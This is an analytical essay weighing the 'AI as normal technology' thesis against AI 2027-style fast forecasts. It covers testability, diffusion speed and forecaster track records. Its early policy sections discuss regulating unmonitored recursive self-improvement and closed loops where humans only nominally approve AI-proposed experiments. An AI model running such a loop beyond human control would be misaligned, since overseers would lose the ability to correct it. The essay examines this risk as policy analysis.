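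A rule about the self-improvement loop plainly breaks with the 2025 essay in one way. Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 guide traced AI's harms to its deployment, not its development, whereas the rule would apply inside the laboratory, before deployment. Narayanan's reason for the rule is the possible loss of human control, not an intelligence explosion. The joint essay with the *AI 2027* authors had moved in this direction in November 2025 by recommending the prevention of unmonitored self-improvement.

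The break is smaller when judged by how drastic the policy would be. A law on closed loops would have only one of Kapoor and Narayanan's three features of a drastic policy. It would be precautionary, but a legislature could pass it in the normal way, and its burden would fall on the company that creates the danger. Narayanan compared targets for regulation and quoted with approval OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, but he didn't call for a ban or say what the regulation should require. Casar, by contrast, said in November that a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would be narrower than his superintelligence bill, was a priority for the next Congress.

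A rule of this kind should be easier to enforce than a ban on dangerous knowledge, because few companies have enough computing power to run the loop at the frontier. Defining the loop is harder. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the problem of distinguishing it from routine AI development. Suppose an employee approves every experiment that an AI proposes but has stopped reading the proposals, so that a person is formally involved but nobody is in control. A regulator would have to judge the quality of the supervision, which is much less clear-cut than counting computing operations.

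*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, similarly criticizes OpenAI's own threshold for self-improvement, arguing that its indicators are impossible to measure. It proposes that development halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as determined by an independent body. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 350 hours in about 11 months, in the autumn of 2027. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were off by a factor of 2.3, that date would move by about four months in either direction. The rule is simple, but time horizons measure what a model can do on test tasks, and a company's model could pass the two-month limit while people still directed all of the company's research.

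On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This part of the announcement may matter more if research keeps accelerating, because a fixed wait slows a shorter development cycle proportionally more. It adds about 8% if a new generation takes six months to build, and would add nearly half if AI shortened that to one month. The wait is voluntary, and a competitor that doesn't adopt it would gain two weeks with every generation.

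## Disputes over the grades

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about what would count as a failed forecast, so the two sides can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. In some of these disputes one side is fairly clearly right, but in others they are arguing about different versions of the same claim.

### Whether the thesis can fail

In the summer of 2025, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that his group had tried and failed to get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by some particular year. He therefore guessed their timeline from an analogy they had used. They had compared their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but not for electricity. Industrialisation and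 electrification came about 50 to 100 years apart, so Alexander took that as their rough timeline, though he admitted that they might have meant 25 years or 200.

His complaint became stronger that September, when Narayanan and Kapoor called their thesis a very weak claim. *On different worldviews*, a blog post, describes their view as "more like the null hypothesis" than a position. The blogger means this as a criticism, but scientists routinely test null hypotheses, and need only know which result would make them reject one.

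In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks both camps are now close to stating truisms, and that their only real disagreement is whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, but better. The argument works by induction. Suppose AI can do every job better than a person, and that it ends up doing any job it can do better. AI then takes all the existing jobs, then any new jobs this creates, and so on. Someone who rejects the first assumption can just as easily conclude that some jobs will remain for people.

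The induction gives no date by which AI "ends up doing that job", so it settles less than it seems to. Hospitals and courts could take forty years to hand over work that AI does better, and both the induction and the slow forecast would still hold. theahura avoids the dispute about diffusion by assuming that diffusion is eventually completed, which Narayanan and Kapoor never denied.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply to the charge of vagueness is that they offer a causal framework whose stages can be tested separately. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they described plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system that would detect when agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field. Suppose agents reached that level in accounting. The claim that institutions set the pace would fail for that field if accounting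 firms reorganised within a year, and pass if they took fifteen years.

This is a good answer only if someone sets the threshold and the number of years beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor have done something similar in a few places, such as their prediction about geopolitical forecasting and their admission about strong AGI within a decade, so the essay's forecast can be proved wrong. The September 2025 restatement is difficult or impossible to prove wrong, and anyone who falls back on it after a year that goes against the essay's forecast is no longer defending a forecast. Alexander has the better argument about that version.

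### Whether capability surprises count

Narayanan and Kapoor expect fast capability growth, and they told readers that a new breakthrough shouldn't make them more sceptical of the normal-technology view. But the slow-diffusion forecast depends on at least two limits to what AI can do, so a breakthrough could be a reason for more scepticism.

One disputed claim is that few real-world tasks are like chess, where machines left people far behind. Alexander objected that people keep mistaking the current record for the limit. He suggested that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the ceiling for forecasting at professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant a fixed ceiling. Better polling makes elections easier to predict, they argued, and people can learn from AI, so progress in AI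 may improve both human and AI performance.

That reply makes the prediction harder to refute. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the human teams had only "simple automated tools". If they may also use the best AI, they can copy its answers and tie, so AI can never clearly win. The same essay concedes that in chess, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. A fairer test would show the bots' forecasts to Metaculus's ten professionals and check whether the combined team still beats the bots alone. If it didn't, people would have little to add to the bots' forecasts, as in chess, however well they scored unaided.

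The other limit is how fast AI can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took two decades because safety limited how quickly they could build up driving experience. Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. He concludes that the delay comes mostly from AI needing far more data than a person does, and he sees no reason why that should last. If AI could learn from a few examples as well as people do, slow adoption would hold back its development much less.

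Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this in their essay. They note that language models can already learn a limited set of tasks from a handful of examples, but doubt that any single breakthrough will extend this to all tasks. Faster learning also wouldn't remove every delay, since an AI that learns from very few patients still has to wait to see which of them fall ill.

How much a capability surprise counts against the slow-diffusion forecast depends on its type. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about diffusion, since a proof needs no customers, training period or permission. A model that learned an unfamiliar office job from a week of watching someone do it would be much stronger evidence against the forecast, because it would remove some of the work of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most of the capability surprises so far, but they were wrong to suggest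 that no breakthrough should change anyone's mind.

### "Unless and until"

Narayanan said in July 2026 that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives. This exception was not entirely new. AI as Normal Technology had already acknowledged, in a footnote to its September 2025 guide, that the whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement. Narayanan also spoke about four months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, so he can't have invented the exception to explain that result away.

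An exception can be sincere and still protect a forecast too well. Suppose one person predicts that a dam will break and flood a valley within ten years, and another predicts that the valley will stay dry for decades unless the dam breaks. If the dam breaks in the third year, the second person was wrong, even though they stated the condition honestly and the valley was dry until then. *AI 2027* is a story about self-improvement, so a slow forecast that exempts self-improvement would no longer contradict it.

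In the joint essay of November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that strong AGI within a decade would count against them. But they thought their framework could remain helpful if strong AGI came more gradually, through long experience of the real world.

#### What would trigger the exception

"Discontinuity" is a poor trigger because neither camp expects one. The AI Futures Project says in its reply that its model has no discontinuities, since even faster-than-exponential growth is continuous. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but still dangerous to ski down. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. Research could therefore speed up tenfold between 2027 and 2030 without any particular day on which the framework stopped being correct.

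A more usable trigger is the closed loop that Narayanan proposed regulating, in which people no longer effectively take part. An inspector could look for such a loop, though some cases would be hard to judge. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. If people at a company choose the goals, buy the chips and throw out the bad ideas, then the company is improving itself, and companies improved their own tools long before AI.

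Disagreement over the definition of recursive self-improvement could easily spoil the test. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast of a 60% chance that AI would reach the threshold of recursive self-improvement by 2028. Clark could declare in 2028 that AI had reached it, while Narayanan could look at the same laboratory and see people still making the important decisions.

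In Narayanan's defence, most of his forecast falls outside the exception. He expects no sudden change even if AI automates every task in most cognitive jobs. That level of automation could arrive without a closed loop, and if mass unemployment followed within a year or two, his forecast would be wrong. The exception is honest, but his critics are right that he should name an observable trigger, such as a rate of progress or a share of research decisions that AI makes without review.

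### Whether slow effects discredit the fast camp

In May 2026, Thompson could point to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising pay and employment among radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable to AI. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said AI still couldn't perform a single job from 2022 from end to end. People who dislike the fast forecasts often treat facts like these as refuting them.

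The fast camp replies that the large effects it predicts come later. In *AI 2027*, they follow the automation of AI research. Its authors agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 that AI is a normal technology until something close to strong AGI exists. This reply could be a convenient excuse, so it helps that one of them, Alexander, has published dates. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and estimates the "diffusion gap", the delay between AGI and AI actually doing half of them.

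| Alexander's estimate | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | By 2027 | By 2034 |
| Diffusion gap | Less than 3 years | Less than 10 years |

If the two estimates are independent, there is about a 6% chance (25% of 25%) that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and does half of knowledge work within three years of arriving. Other combinations of arrival date and adoption speed also lead to AGI doing half of knowledge work by 2030, and the two estimates are probably correlated, so the full probability is higher, but still far too low for an ordinary 2026 to discredit his forecast. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

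Alexander reaches his ten-year estimate by reasoning about diffusion much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. He starts from the personal computer, which he thinks took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them, and shortens this because AI has spread faster so far. If adoption takes longer than he estimates, he expects regulation to be the main cause, but he notes that it has held up Waymo's cars for only about five years. He thinks adoption could be quicker mainly because AGI could do the installation itself, including security work and staff training. His ten-year median isn't very far from "decades". The two camps differ more about when highly capable AI will exist and whether it will then speed up its own adoption.

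The second argument about timing in the AI Futures Project's reply is that the average firm doesn't matter much, because the important adopters in the scenario are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. National productivity figures can't show whether those three are adopting AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor can't easily respond about the armed forces, because their essay explicitly leaves out military AI.

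Alexander also argued that AI was already spreading fast through cautious professions. The most aggressive users set the pace, he wrote, and they don't wait for their institutions. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors differently, citing an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

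The two surveys evidently measured different things, and neither is enough to establish how much medicine has changed. Later data show that many American workers use AI for only a small part of the week, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. Alexander is right that people often adopt AI without asking their employers. That also helps explain why so much of the use stays shallow, since a doctor acting alone can't reorganise how a hospital works.

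The timing defence therefore succeeds for 2026, but it will expire at a date that depends on the forecaster. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, from the slow camp, gives it about 20%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 60%, reaching 2029 without an explosion is twice as likely on Erdil's view (80% against 40%), while an explosion is three times as likely on Kokotajlo's. Either result would be better evidence of which forecaster is right than any economic statistic for 2026. Reaching 2029 without an explosion would count little against Alexander's forecast.

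### The word "normal"

Thompson says that, on Narayanan and Kapoor's account, a normal technology can inflate financial bubbles, create monopolies that governments have to break up or control, destroy some kinds of job, cause a period of dangerous accidents before regulation catches up, and start an arms race between attackers and defenders. Thompson admires their essay and offers this list as a point in its favour, since railways, meatpacking and computer viruses did all of this without ending the world.

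The list also shows that the word "normal" is little help in predicting what will happen. A stock-market crash, the loss of millions of jobs, and the change Narayanan and Kapoor themselves foresee would all be normal in this sense. They expect AI eventually to do most cognitive tasks, while people mainly specify and control its work. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, before which most jobs were manual labour, though few people who lived through that revolution would have called it normal.

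Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded part of the point. In AI as Normal Technology, they explained that they wanted people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that they weren't sorting inventions into normal and abnormal ones. They said "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" because it signalled an alternative to the superintelligence view.

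That is a reasonable way to choose a title, but it produced a poor technical term, because "normal" can refer to how a technology spreads or to how much it changes. Narayanan and Kapoor mean mostly how it spreads. A minister who takes the word to mean that nothing special is needed has misunderstood them, because they want heavy spending on resilience. The description of Narayanan's October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), is less catchy but clearer. It suggests that AI may be close enough to past revolutionary technologies for them to serve as a road map.

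Ethan Zuckerman prefers the word "weird" to "normal". His Prospect article *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its social effects are hard to predict, noting that chatbots feeding people's delusions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections hadn't materialised. But "weird" describes the technology itself better than "normal" does. An engineer in 1900 could calculate what a motor would do before switching it on, while an AI company often has to test a new model to find out what it can do.

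The critics are right that the forecast is badly named, but it could still be accurate.

#### Critics who think the essay concedes too much

In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) argues that "normal" is far too generous. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book, *AI Snake Oil*, defined snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". She asks what changed between the book and the essay, and denies that AI has begun to work as advertised. In her view, calling AI normal presents it as the next step in inevitable progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that business and military interests shaped factory automation while engineers presented it as neutral science.

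Watters's doubts about AI's capability are hard to maintain after a year in which AI proved famous conjectures. They hold up better when applied to AI companies' advertising, since the office agents promised for 2025 mostly failed. Her charge that Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as inevitable is partly unfair. They expressly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and much of their essay is about the choices that people and institutions still have. But those choices mostly concern how to use and control AI. Watters wants people to be able to refuse it, and the essay offers little to a school that would rather not adopt AI at all.

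### Right direction, unproven speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams takes an intermediate position. He breaks the fast view into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable people, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams thinks the fast camp is right about the direction of each change but has not established its speed or scale.

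He counts himself a "responsible" sceptic, one who accepts that capabilities are growing rapidly and doesn't predict that progress in deep learning is about to stall. His general reason for doubt is that the fast view predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history, and such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no argument that rules it out, so he concludes that sceptics must allow that the fast camp may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions.

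His position is more convincing as a reply to Watters than as a way to choose between the two camps, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept most of the directions *AI 2027* predicts. They expect capabilities to keep increasing, AI to do a growing share of AI research, and the long-run effects to be transformative. Being right about direction therefore does little to favor *AI 2027* over their view. The camps disagree about speed and scale, and Williams finds the evidence on both inconclusive.

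He may also be a little ungenerous about speed, because the three claims haven't fared equally. Capabilities have grown at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, by its authors' own estimate, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, so the forecast got more than the direction right. But his verdict on the transformation of the economy fits the evidence well.

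### Judging the forecasters by their conduct

Readers can examine how each forecaster has behaved without waiting until the 2030s. Forecasters who publish dates, check them and change their minds in public give others a way to correct them.

By this standard, *AI 2027* has done best. Its team published dozens of dated numbers, graded them within a year and chose a headline result that made the team look less accurate. They have also revised their forecasts in both directions. Between April and November 2025, according to the joint essay by Kapoor and his co-authors, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. During 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for automated coding moved earlier again. This is roughly how good forecasters should behave, because if they could tell which way their next revision would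 go, they should already have made it.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of AI's development up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this in a conversation with one of them. His record is therefore best on technical questions, where they disagree with him least, and gives much less reason to trust him about how quickly society will change.

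In April 2025 Erdil guessed that AI would fully replace remote workers around 2045, and Patel now gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Erdil seems to have moved about five years towards the fast camp, though the two milestones may not be identical. He has also made checkable predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

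Narayanan and Kapoor have been more open to correction than their lack of numbers suggests. By September 2025 they had held eight to ten moderated conversations with people who expect superintelligence. In the guide, they withdrew their earlier claim that the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast was a cognitive bias. They came to think the feeling had a real cause, because people now get each new capability immediately and constantly have to decide whether to use it. But they declined to answer Alexander point by point, saying that each side would only talk past the other, and their follow-up pieces explain and extend the essay without grading it. When they have changed their views, as on the importance of self-improvement, they have mostly moved towards the fast camp.

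Narayanan and Kapoor have a principled reason for avoiding probabilities. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate it from the rules, but AI catastrophe has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model. Any number would be a personal judgment, and these judgments differ greatly. The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of nuclear war, which they treat as a more ordinary kind of risk. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

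Alexander has the stronger argument in this exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using probabilities of catastrophe to justify policy. That objection is a much weaker reason not to estimate the chance of 4% productivity growth next year, because there are decades of past cases to draw on. They also described their forecast as the median outcome, which is already a claim about probability.

Good conduct makes a forecaster easier to check, but it doesn't make the forecast true. Patel says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo's openness is no reason to share that expectation, but it does mean readers will know by the end of that year whether he was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much" as it did in 2025, and someone will have to decide how much change that phrase allows before the prediction can be graded.
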